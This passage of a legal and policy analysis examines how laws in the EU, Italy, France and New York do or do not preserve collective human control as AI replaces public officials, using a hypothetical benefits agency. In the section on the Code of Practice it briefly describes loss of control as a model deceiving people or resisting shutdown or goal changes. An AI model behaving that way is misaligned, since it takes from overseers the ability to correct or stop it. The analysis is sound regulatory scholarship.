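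The evidence for these effects is uneven. Lund cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, which found that messages about voting could raise turnout. This shows that a platform can change political behaviour, but the researchers tested a deliberate message, not years of ordinary recommendations. Lund also acknowledges that researchers still debate how large and harmful filter bubbles are. The evidence therefore gives more reason to study cumulative influence than to accept any particular estimate of it.

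Although Lund writes about consumers, the reasoning also applies to public agencies. If one benefits agency replaces 480 caseworkers and later reverses the decision, it can recruit experienced people from other agencies. If 50 agencies have made the same change, there may be hardly anyone left to recruit. A regulator that assesses each agency's decision separately could judge each one reversible, even though the combined change is not.

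Lund compares AI rules with the history of chemical regulation. Early European laws dealt with particular substances and hazards, and the EU later adopted a broader system, REACH, to deal with risks across many uses. The comparison is helpful, but nobody has an agreed measure of how much influence people have over their institutions that would be comparable to a laboratory test for a chemical in a river.

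Lund proposes no new legislation and asks regulators to use existing laws more fully, with better access to data and stronger enforcement. In Lund's comparison of legal systems, China has the greatest capacity to act against lawful content that harms society, but it uses centralised state control that Lund considers incompatible with democratic values. Lund's caution has some merit, because a government that can correct every harmful trend in what people watch could also suppress its critics. Rules on cumulative influence that are meant to protect the public could then reduce the public's control.

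### Who authorised the system

Mei and Broyde (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*. They argue that systems which allocate welfare or determine someone's legal status perform acts of government. European law gives people rights against such systems, and American states are experimenting with different rules, but Mei and Broyde think neither approach settles who authorised the systems to govern. The well-run benefits agency can show that a person reviewed each claim, but not that the people who live under its decisions ever agreed to the change.

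In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar grants that the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, often decides reasonably and follows impeccable procedures. But he argues that the authority to exercise power must ultimately come from the community subject to that power, and that good procedures alone cannot supply that authority.

Mei and Broyde draw their alternative from early modern Protestant political thought and American constitutional law. It has three principles, which they call covenant, consociation and resistance. Covenant requires the people to authorise public power through their representatives. Consociation divides that power among communities, such as cities, tribal nations and tenants' councils, which could accept or reject AI systems within their own domains. Resistance lets people lawfully refuse a system that exceeds its authority,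 without waiting for it to harm them.

In a footnote, Mei and Broyde contrast Article 22 of the GDPR with what they call "coordination rights". Article 22 lets one person contest one decision after an organisation has made it. Coordination rights would protect the conditions in which groups can share information, form a judgement and act together. Mei and Broyde do not work out the details, but they base the idea on a theory from the political scientist Barry Weingast. In his theory, a ruler who breaks a constitution can usually punish a single objector, so the constitution holds only if many citizens recognise the breach and respond together. Clear rules help because they let everyone see when the ruler has broken them.

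For the benefits agency, a coordination right might let a claimants' association see how the system treats whole groups, contact the people affected and demand a public hearing before an important change. These details are an illustration, not Mei and Broyde's proposal. The association would not need to find an underpaid claimant first. This would address a weakness of individual rights that showed in the Robodebt tribunals, where claimants kept winning the same argument separately.

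The proposal also has weaknesses. Mei and Broyde leave open how much power a tenants' council could have to block a public system, and what should happen if one city refuses software that the state's police already use. More fundamentally, authorising a system does not preserve people's ability to reverse the decision later. Parliament could approve the agency's system after an exemplary debate, and the agency could still lose 480 caseworkers. Ten years later, voters could legally revoke the approval but could not easily undo its effects.

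Mei and Broyde also disagree with Lund's concern about influence. They note that the medieval church shaped what Europeans believed, whom they married and how they died, and deny that influence alone takes away people's agency. They would ask whether people recognise the authority behind the influence and can resist it. This usefully corrects the idea that every recommendation system threatens freedom. But the church needed believers to staff its parishes and pay its tithes, which gave them power over it that people may lack over an institution run by AI.

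### Whether other laws should do this work

Supporters of the AI Act and the GDPR can fairly reply that these laws were never meant to settle such questions. As the National Board of Trade notes, the AI Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. A law that makes products safe enough to sell across borders would be an unusual place to decide how many officials a country should employ. On this view, voters, unions and competition authorities should protect collective control, and the AI Act has not failed by leaving that work to them.

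Labour law can address automation directly. Mei and Broyde cite *Fibreboard*, a 1964 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a company should have bargained with its union before replacing maintenance workers with a contractor. The court limited its ruling to the facts of the case, but replacing staff with AI resembles what the company did. Under a similar rule, the benefits agency's 500 caseworkers could have negotiated over how many would stay and how they would keep their skills.

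Such a right is most useful before the change because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, unions lose leverage when employers can replace their members with AI. A union also represents its members, who might sensibly accept generous redundancy payments even if the public would prefer to keep their expertise.

Competition law already takes scale into account. A practice that is harmless in a small firm may be unlawful in a dominant one, and the EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on the largest platforms. These rules could stop one company from supplying the AI systems on which every bank and ministry depends, but they would not stop a hundred competing companies from each replacing their staff. Competition is one of the main pressures towards automation, so enforcing competition law more strictly could even speed automation up. If a country's banks agreed to keep human loan officers,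 they might be accused of running a cartel.

Elections have the widest reach, because an elected parliament can change any of these rules, restrict what its army automates, and pay for staff that an agency would rather cut. They are the best answer to Mei and Broyde where the government runs the system, because voters can remove the people who approved it. But elections reward politicians for attending to visible problems, which gives them little reason to examine a benefits system that pays everyone correctly.

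Sahoo (2026) warns in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments preoccupied with immediate crises could slowly lose the experts who see further ahead, and then lack the people needed to challenge very advanced AI. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with procedures for contesting decisions. These time ranges follow from Sahoo's assumptions and are not forecasts. The underlying argument deserves more weight, because a right to challenge a system is of little use once nobody has the expertise to challenge it.

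A party could still win an election on a promise to restore human decisions at the benefits agency. To keep that promise, it would have to hire and train another 480 caseworkers, and claimants would depend on the AI system for their payments in the meantime.

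## Existing rules that protect human roles or society as a whole

A legislature can avoid that position by acting while the experienced caseworkers are still in their jobs. Italy and France already reserve some decisions for people, New York restricts the use of AI to replace public employees, and the EU requires ride-hailing and delivery platforms to review their software with workers' representatives. Other rules require companies or governments to consider AI's effects on society. Most of these rules have other purposes, such as protecting jobs or fair trials, so some help collective control much more than others.

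### Decisions that Italian law reserves for people

A reserved decision is one that a human must make, regardless of what an AI system can do. Italy reserved some decisions this way in September 2025 with Law 132 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Under Article 15, a magistrate (a judge or prosecutor) always decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what measures to adopt. Article 7 leaves medical decisions to doctors.

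Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 15 of the Italian law has no exceptions. An Italian court therefore couldn't let an AI system decide small claims, even if the system made fewer mistakes than judges and both parties preferred it.

The rule is harder to apply to a judge who uses AI for part of the work. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, explains that the original bill allowed AI only for organising judicial work and for legal research, but Parliament dropped this restriction. Galgani approves, because nobody can reliably separate supporting a decision from making one. For example, software that transcribes a hearing begins to assess the case once it also picks out the main arguments. Galgani thinks a strict ban would mostly have led judges to hide their use of AI.

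Some Italian scholars still read Article 15 as keeping AI out of the core of judging. Galgani considers this utopian, and such a ban would probably be unenforceable, since a judge can consult a chatbot at home. But the looser reading leaves a large gap, because a judge who signs 2,000 AI drafts a year formally takes the decisions, just like one who writes 200 judgments. A country whose judges switched from writing judgments to signing drafts at this rate would need a tenth as many judges, and Article 15 sets no minimum number of judges or hours per case.

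Article 15 also sets no penalty for breaching it. A party would normally have to appeal and argue that the judge did not really make the decision, which is difficult without knowing how the judge wrote the judgment. The justice ministry regulates AI used to organise the courts and, until the AI Act fully applies, also authorises any use of AI in the ordinary courts. Galgani would like the council that governs Italy's judiciary to have an explicit role in choosing these tools, and notes that its Spanish counterpart issued its own instruction on AI in January 2026. This matters for collective control because a government that chooses the software every judge consults could gain influence over the courts while judges still sign every ruling.

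Under Article 14 of the Italian law, public administrations may use AI only to support official decisions, and a person keeps the power to decide and sole responsibility for the result. Enrico Carloni, an administrative lawyer whom Galgani quotes with approval, thinks this could require much more than keeping a human in the loop. If courts accepted all its implications, agencies could hardly make significant use of AI in decisions about particular people, because officials who had to truly master each case would lose the speed and volume that make AI attractive. On this reading, the benefits agency could not replace 500 caseworkers with an AI system and 20 overseers.

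Courts may well not go that far. Article 14 begins by directing agencies to use AI to work faster and provide more services, and they must meet its requirements with their existing staff and budget. Under Article 3, the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The agency could argue that 20 trained overseers who take responsibility for the decisions are enough.

Article 3 also contains the law's most ambitious rule, that the use of AI must not prejudice the democratic conduct of institutional and political life or the powers of local institutions. Article 6 excludes defence and national security from the rest of the law but still applies this principle to them, so it covers activities that the AI Act excludes completely. The principle applies even if the system is not faulty and no person has been injured. A court could use it to interpret other rules, for example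 in a dispute over a city council whose functions had passed to software run by a ministry. However, the article gives no test for deciding when AI has prejudiced democratic life and makes no particular authority responsible for checking.

### A French limit on rules that change themselves

France's Constitutional Council set a narrower but more precise limit in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. Parliament had amended the 1978 data protection act to let public bodies take more individual decisions by algorithm alone. The senators who challenged the amendment objected that officials would give up their judgement and that self-learning systems could apply rules the administration did not know.

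The Council upheld the amendment because it came with safeguards. An agency has to disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. It cannot use sensitive data, such as health data, in such a decision. If the person appeals to the agency, it has to reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm.

The Council also required the body responsible for the system to understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it treated a particular person. An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval.

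Suppose the benefits agency's system decides by itself which claims to pay and changes its income limit every week to save money. Under the French decision, the agency would have to stop using the system this way, even if each new limit produced sensible results. A claimant could ask an administrative court to annul a refusal, and the court could demand to see how the algorithm works. The condition protects something close to explicit influence, because it requires people to set the policy that the system carries out.

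The French position on secrecy is also stricter than the CJEU's in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a judge weighs a company's trade secrets against the person's interest in an explanation. If a French agency cannot disclose how its algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it must not let that algorithm decide alone. A supplier that wants to keep its method secret therefore cannot sell the agency a fully automatic system.

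The condition is easy to satisfy in other ways. An agency could use a model that learned its rules once and never changes them, although it must still be able to explain the model. An official could also approve each weekly change after glancing at a summary. The limit covers decisions based solely on an algorithm, so an agency whose caseworkers sign each decision could claim that the limit does not apply. After the SCHUFA judgment, a claimant could dispute this, but only by showing how little the caseworkers contributed.

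### New York's protection of public jobs

New York went further in protecting workers. Its Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act) originally also protected the people affected by officials' decisions. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, it barred state agencies from using automated systems for benefits or other decisions that materially affect people without meaningful human review. Reviewers had to understand the system and have authority to change its decisions.

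That requirement never took effect, because the February 2025 amendment, published by the New York State Senate, deleted it. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports in its critical history *New York’s LOADinG Act* that a second law restored impact assessments and some human review in December 2025, and that another amendment removed them two months later. The changes were hard to follow even for people close to them. NYSUT (2025), the state's teachers' union, told legislators that the February 2025 amendment had made human review compulsory, when it had removed the requirement.

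The job protections survived each revision. Under the state's Civil Service Law, the use of AI may not lead to the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of a public employee, including a cut in regular hours or pay. It also may not lead to the "transfer of existing duties and functions" from employees to an AI system. The law counts software as an AI system if it meaningfully influences matters such as eligibility for government benefits, but not if it only does basic calculations or follows fixed rules.

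The protection at first covered state employees. According to CSEA's *Legislative Victory* (2026), a leaflet from a public employees' union, it now also covers employees of counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public universities. The Manhattan Institute puts the full-time workforce of local governments and school districts outside New York City at 452,298 in 2022.

If the benefits agency were in New York, it could not replace 480 of its 500 caseworkers with AI. It also could not keep all 500 on full pay and have the AI system assess claims, because that would transfer an existing duty. The New York Act protects implicit influence more directly than anything in the AI Act or the GDPR, because the state still needs its caseworkers however accurate the AI system is.

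Employees and unions would mostly enforce the Act through workplace grievances and the Public Employment Relations Board, which settles public-sector labour disputes. The Manhattan Institute found no reported dispute under the Act so far, though such cases often become public only after a year or more. It describes an earlier complaint from Nassau County, where the union CSEA objected that the district attorney's office had cut its members' overtime by automating case data entry. The Act did not yet cover counties, so the union relied on its contract and on bargaining law. It could now also cite the Act in a similar complaint.

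The Act has large gaps. The 2024 version also barred agencies from giving AI future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, but the first amendment to the Act removed this, so a new programme can rely on AI from the start. The Act does not define "displacement", and an agency that cuts posts to save money can deny that AI was the reason. It leaves enforcement largely to people with their own jobs at stake and gives the public no matching right to complain. Under the February 2026 amendment, as published on the New York State Senate's site, the protections expire on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews them.

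The Manhattan Institute objects that government exists to serve citizens, not to maximise public employment. Employees are organised and gain a lot from the Act, while each taxpayer loses a little and has no reason to campaign against it. The total loss could be large. The think tank cites an estimate that saving one minute on each of the 143 million complex but repetitive transactions the British central government handles every year would free 1,200 person-years of work.

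This criticism applies most strongly to the Act's breadth. If software enters case data into a database in Nassau County, the public loses very little control over its prosecutors, yet the Act protects that data entry as firmly as the assessment of a disability claim. A law aimed at collective control could let agencies automate data entry and require them to keep enough people who can decide claims unaided. It would cost less and be easier to defend to voters waiting for their payments.

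### Platforms, workers and combined effects

Nassau County's employees had a union that could object to a change in how the office worked. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers' representatives a regular role in reviewing the software that manages couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app.

Article 10 requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect the people working for it. An evaluation across thousands of rides could reveal that the software pays some drivers less for the same work. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

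Article 10 also sets stricter rules than the AI Act on overseers. The platform must employ enough of them and may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing their job, which includes overriding the system. The AI Act requires overseers to have authority but does not protect them from punishment for using it.

Under the same article, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. Article 11 entitles the worker to an explanation, to written reasons for the most serious decisions, and to a human review with an answer within two weeks. If these rules had applied to Uber between 2018 and 2022, its systems could not lawfully have suspended drivers without a human decision.

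However, reserving only the most serious decisions for humans keeps few people in their roles. If a platform closed 30,000 accounts a year and a person spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, enough for about six full-time employees. Software could still set pay and assign work for every driver on the platform.

Data protection authorities enforce these articles as far as they concern personal data, and can impose fines on the scale of the GDPR's. Labour authorities and courts deal with the rest. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so where a state has missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot rely on Articles 10 and 11 directly against the platform. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

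The directive does not cover the benefits agency, and its evaluations concern workers' conditions and rights, not the public's influence. Its method would still suit the agency well. Every two years, managers, caseworkers and claimants' associations could together examine the system's effects, including how many people could still do the work without the system.

### Assessments before an organisation uses AI

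Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. It does not apply to systems used in critical infrastructure. Like most of the rules for Annex III systems, it takes effect in December 2027.

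The benefits agency would have to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups of people the system will affect, and what harm it could do them. It would also have to set out its arrangements for human oversight and its plans for dealing with problems, including complaints. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results and, as a public authority, enter a summary in an EU database. Police and migration authorities use a section of the database that is closed to the public.

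The Article 27 assessment comes at the right time, while the agency can still decide against the system. But it covers harm to people affected by the system's use, so the agency could report that 20 competent overseers will review the decisions without mentioning that 500 people used to make them. Article 27 requires neither public consultation nor official approval, so the agency can start using the system once it has completed and submitted the assessment. Ben Green's proposal for prior justification would require public approval before the agency could use the system.

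### What "loss of control" means for AI companies

The AI Act addresses harm beyond the individual most directly in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk to include serious negative effects on "society as a whole" that can spread widely and that result from these models' special capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

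Companies can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control is narrower than structural disempowerment. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because the model deceives them or resists changes to its goals.

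Under this definition, the benefits agency has not lost control if it can switch its system off at any moment, even if nobody is left to do the work afterwards. It would have lost control under Chin and colleagues' definition, which is about achieving goals. The Code's definition suits its purpose because a developer can test whether a model resists shutdown, but not whether Portugal still has enough caseworkers.

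The Code also tells companies to look for risks beyond the four it names, and its examples include risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power. A developer could therefore have to consider whether its model might help a small group dominate a government. This requirement is the best opportunity to address structural disempowerment under the AI Act, but it is a small one. Each developer examines its own model, but people may lose influence because thousands of customers lawfully use models from several companies. No single developer knows how many people those customers have replaced, and none could restore the jobs by changing its model.

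### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Article 5 requires governments to take measures to prevent the use of AI to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions. They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

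The word "effectiveness" could cover a slow loss of influence even if every system works as its owner intends. If a parliament's committees could no longer understand the laws that AI systems drafted for them, parliament would be less effective, whether or not the drafts contained errors. Article 16 also requires governments to set up procedures for assessing AI's effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The European Parliament failed to secure some changes to the AI Act, including the addition of democracy to the Act's own risk assessments.

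The convention's effect will depend on each government. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their progress but cannot fine them or strike down a law. A government that is moving power from parliament to its AI systems would be in charge of the measures meant to prevent this.

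The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. Galgani notes that the EU's Official Journal published the text on 13 May 2026. Publication does not count as a ratification, and a state that has only signed has no duty yet to carry out Article 5.

The table applies each rule to an agency that lawfully replaces 480 of its 500 caseworkers with an accurate AI system, assuming the agency is in that rule's jurisdiction.

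| Rule | Main enforcer | Effect on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 14 | Courts | Probably allowed, but prohibited on Carloni's reading |
| France, decision 2018-765 DC | Administrative courts | Allowed, unless the system decides alone and revises its own rules without approval |
| New York, LOADinG Act | Public Employment Relations Board | Prohibited until July 2028 |
| EU, Platform Work Directive | Data protection and labour authorities | Not covered |
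| AI Act, Article 27 | Market surveillance authorities | Allowed after an assessment |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | AI Office | Not covered, because the duties fall on the model's developer |
| Council of Europe convention | Each government, which reports to the other parties | Depends on national measures |

Only the New York Act clearly prohibits the change, and its purpose is to protect employees. Italy's Article 3 and the convention's Article 5 come closest to describing the public's loss, but neither specifies what an agency must do about it.

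### What environmental law could add

Smuha looked for more practical tools in environmental law, which has long dealt with harm that builds up slowly and has many causes. Fifty factories can ruin a river even if no single one releases enough waste to make anyone ill. Because a clean river matters to everyone, EU law protects it even when nobody can prove that the water made them sick.

One of these tools is a public impact assessment. Before building a road or power station that is likely to have significant environmental effects, a developer has to study those effects, and the public can comment before the authorities decide. Smuha proposes that an administration do the same before it designs or buys an AI system, and that it examine the system's effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights. The administration would publish the assessment on its website and invite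 comments. After adopting the system, the administration would evaluate it regularly, allow independent audits and publish at least the auditors' findings.

At the benefits agency, somebody could then ask how long a return to manual work would take, and the agency would have to address this before it dismissed anyone. An impact assessment obliges an authority to consider harm but not necessarily to prevent it, so the agency might still go ahead with the dismissals, though parliament would know what it was giving up.

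Smuha also recommends independent monitoring, modelled on the European Environment Agency, which gathers information for governments and the public. A similar body for AI could track effects that no single deployer can see, such as 50 agencies all dismissing their caseworkers within the same few years. Italy's Law 132 makes a modest start by setting up an observatory on AI and work under the labour ministry. The observatory monitors effects on the labour market and identifies the sectors most affected, but it is chaired by the minister or a representative and has no extra budget.

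Measurement is the main difficulty, as Smuha acknowledges, because the rule of law is less tangible than an oil spill. She suggests breaking such interests into parts, as existing rule-of-law indices do. Some of these parts would be easy to count for public agencies. A monitor could ask each agency how many cases its staff could decide in a month with the AI system switched off, and test the answer with a short trial. If the figure fell from 8,000 cases to 300, parliament would have a clear warning, although the figure would not capture everything people mean by influence. Influence over culture would be much harder to measure this way.

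The remaining tools are rights from the Aarhus Convention, an international environmental agreement. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. Members of the public may comment on certain decisions, and the authority must consider their comments and give reasons for its decision. They can also go to court if an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law, though countries differ on who may sue.

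Applied to AI, the right to information would let a journalist or a claimants' association learn how the benefits system treats people in general, which they couldn't learn from an explanation of an individual decision. Smuha would extend this right to systems that authorities buy from private companies, with exceptions for privacy and for interests such as national security. People using the right to go to court would not have to prove individual or collective harm. These rights would give groups some of the shared knowledge that Mei and Broyde's coordination rights depend on.

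The European Commission's draft AI Act, which Smuha assessed in 2021, offered the public none of these rights, or even a right to complain to the authorities. The final Act is better, since Article 85 lets anyone complain and Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. But it still has no general right to information about public AI systems, no duty to consult the public about them and no right to challenge them in court on society's behalf.

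Smuha does not claim that environmental law always works. Participation takes time, and well-funded groups can use it to delay projects that most people want. A benefits office that faced a lawsuit over each software update might keep an older, worse system. The rights would work best for large changes, such as the first use of AI in a service or a deep cut in the staff who can run the service by hand.

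### The case against reserving work for people

Rules that keep people in a process make the results worse if AI would do the work better. In *Automation Rights*, the employment law scholar Lobel (2024) argues that lawmakers ignore this. They compare AI with perfection instead of with human decision-makers, who are often slow, biased and inconsistent, and they demand a human in the loop most strongly where mistakes are most serious. Lobel proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people, and argues that the law should sometimes forbid human intervention.

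Aviation rules already let airliners fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel also points to people who are legally entitled to have their criminal records cleared and to vote again, but who never get through the paperwork. Automatic clearing would give them both without the paperwork.

Aziz Huq, another American legal scholar, reached a related conclusion in the 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*. Huq found that neither accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons nor human dignity could justify a general right to have a person decide, and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

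These arguments are hard to answer on behalf of an individual claimant. If the machine is more accurate, gives better reasons and decides in a day instead of three months, she has little to gain from a human decision.

One can reply that some decisions are reserved for humans to protect the public's control over the state, rather than to make each decision more accurate. Lobel compares people and machines on six points: performance, access, openness to explanation, ease of detecting failures, capacity to improve, and liability. None of these covers whether the public could still change course if it stopped trusting the system or the people who run it. An AI system could outperform people on all six while the agency using it lost its last employees able to work without it.

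Lobel treats job loss as a serious question separate from safety, and would address it through retraining, taxation and social welfare. Separating the two helps keep safety arguments honest, because a union should not call a driverless truck dangerous only to save its members' jobs. But if a country automates first and negotiates the new social contract later, workers will already have lost much of their bargaining power.

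The reply does not justify human involvement everywhere. Clearing criminal records automatically takes little discretion away from officials and restores people's right to vote, so it probably increases the public's influence. Software that makes government documents easier to search, another of Lobel's examples, probably does too. The case for reserving work for humans is strongest where officials exercise judgement or force on the state's behalf, as judges, police officers and benefits caseworkers do.

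Even there, supporters of reserving decisions for people should acknowledge that more claimants may receive wrong decisions. Suppose the AI system decides 3% of claims wrongly and experienced caseworkers decide 5% wrongly. If caseworkers decided all 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 more claimants would receive a wrong decision than if the AI system decided them all. If caseworkers decided only a fifth of the claims unaided, to keep the skill alive, the increase would be 400. Deciding that fifth would take 100 full-time caseworkers, at eight hours per claim. If parliament then ordered the agency to stop using AI, the agency would still need 400 more caseworkers, but the first 100 could train them.

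The agency could spare many of the 400 claimants by running the system after the caseworker has decided and reviewing any case where the two disagree. It should also choose the claims at random, so that poorer or less persistent claimants do not bear the whole burden of keeping the public in control.

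## Whether the rules hold when automation pays

Keeping 100 caseworkers to decide claims that software could decide would cost the benefits agency money every year, and a finance minister would eventually ask why it kept them. Most other limits on AI will face the same question. In 2025 and 2026, legislators in Brussels, London and Denver reopened several of these limits, some before they had begun to apply.

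### How better AI makes the same rule more expensive

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value people forgo by limiting AI, the stronger the incentive to get around the limit. They expect companies to have strong economic reasons to delegate authority to AI, regardless of the spirit or letter of the law.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year and the law requires an employee to review each one, which costs €20. At first the bank's AI system gets 5% of applications wrong, each mistake costs the bank €1,000, and reviewers catch half of them. Review then saves an average of €25 per application, so the bank would pay for it even without the law. A few years later the system gets only 1% wrong, and reviewers still catch half of the mistakes. Review now saves €5 per application but still costs €20. The same law therefore costs the bank €1.5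 million a year, which gives it a reason to cut each review to two minutes or lobby for repeal.

The argument also applies between countries. If only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may be those whose populations have lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think limits depend on international coordination, though they say even stopgaps may be important steps towards something more robust.

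The AI Act partly guards against this problem because it also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, as the law firm Cooley notes in its guide to the 2026 amendments. A bank in Singapore that lends to people in Portugal would have to follow the same rules as a Portuguese bank. But a European company would still bear the extra cost when it competed in Asia, and Europe might grow more slowly.

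Legislators sometimes keep expensive rules for a long time despite incentives to repeal them. The EU adopted a directive in 1993 that gives workers at least four weeks' paid leave a year, and the rule has survived even though American federal law requires none. But paid leave differs from human review in two ways that favour the pessimists. Its cost stays at about a thirteenth of the working year, whereas the cost of human review rises as AI improves. Workers can also strike to defend paid leave, which works only as long as employers need them.

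### The AI Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. Companies and member states had complained that the technical standards were not ready, so nobody could be sure how to show compliance. The Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also wanted to "get rid of regulatory clutter" more broadly, according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. At that hearing, members of Parliament questioned whether the changes would bring legal certainty and how much American technology companies had influenced them.

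The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards and other supporting tools were available, and no later than December 2027 for Annex III uses. Parliament's draft report replaced this condition with fixed dates, a change that sporting goods makers had wanted, according to European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources*. The fixed dates were the latest the Commission's version allowed, so the change gave companies certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start.

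The negotiations moved quickly. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 13 March, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Parliament's two lead committees approved theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May, and the committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). The legislators adopted the final text on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties it postponed would have begun.

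The Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The wording of Article 14 on human oversight stayed the same. The Commission had proposed that providers no longer register systems they themselves exempt from high-risk status, but Parliament and the Council kept this duty. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive data to correct bias, and added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

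However, Article 14 now covers less, because most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission will instead write the relevant health and safety requirements into a separate law on machines. This change probably matters little for collective control, since AI in machinery, such as a safety sensor on a factory robot, doesn't make decisions about people's benefits.

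The change to AI literacy matters more because legislators softened a duty that organisations already had to obey. The duty, in force since February 2025, required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the new wording, the Commission and member states are to "support and facilitate" this learning. Cooley thinks the substance of the duty remains but that organisations will have less to prove. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent, but the literacy duty also covered the many employees who use AI without being official overseers.

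The postponement could also have effects long after December 2027. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and Cooley explains that suppliers can keep selling new units of the same type and model under this exemption. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2030 that its maker launched in November 2027 and never designed for human oversight. Makers who update their software often may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what courts count as a significant change.

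Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. The original Act already set this date, although Cooley lists it among the new deadlines. If the benefits agency installs its system just before December 2027, it could run the system for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

### Article 22 and the Data Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Data Omnibus in the same month as the AI Omnibus. Parliament and the Council have not yet negotiated the Data Omnibus with each other, and its text on Article 22 of the GDPR has changed several times.

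The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. A decision with significant effects could rest solely on automated processing only where one of the three existing exceptions applied. The article would no longer have opened with a right, but it would still have prohibited such decisions unless an exception applied, which is how the CJEU already reads the current text.

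The addition to the contract exception would have changed more. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, a bank cannot call full automation "necessary" for a loan contract if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Under the Commission's text, it would no longer have mattered whether a person could have made the decision. A bank that relied on the contract exception would then have needed reviewers only for the few applicants who asked for human review.

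In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the apparent removal of the Article 22 changes from the Council's early compromise text. A milder version of the changes returned in April. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, this version kept the right and its three exceptions and moved the point about contracts to recital 38. The Council kept this arrangement in its compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), and its draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

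Under the June version of the recital, a bank may fully automate a decision even if a person could also have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the bank should choose the least intrusive one. The bank therefore compares automated methods only with each other and leaves out human review.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the move of much of what remains of the GDPR reform into recitals and regulators' guidance, which do not bind as articles do. This helps anyone who wants to keep people in lending decisions, because a court could still hold that full automation is not "necessary". But a judge interpreting that word would find the legislators' only recent comment on it in recital 38, and that comment favours the bank.

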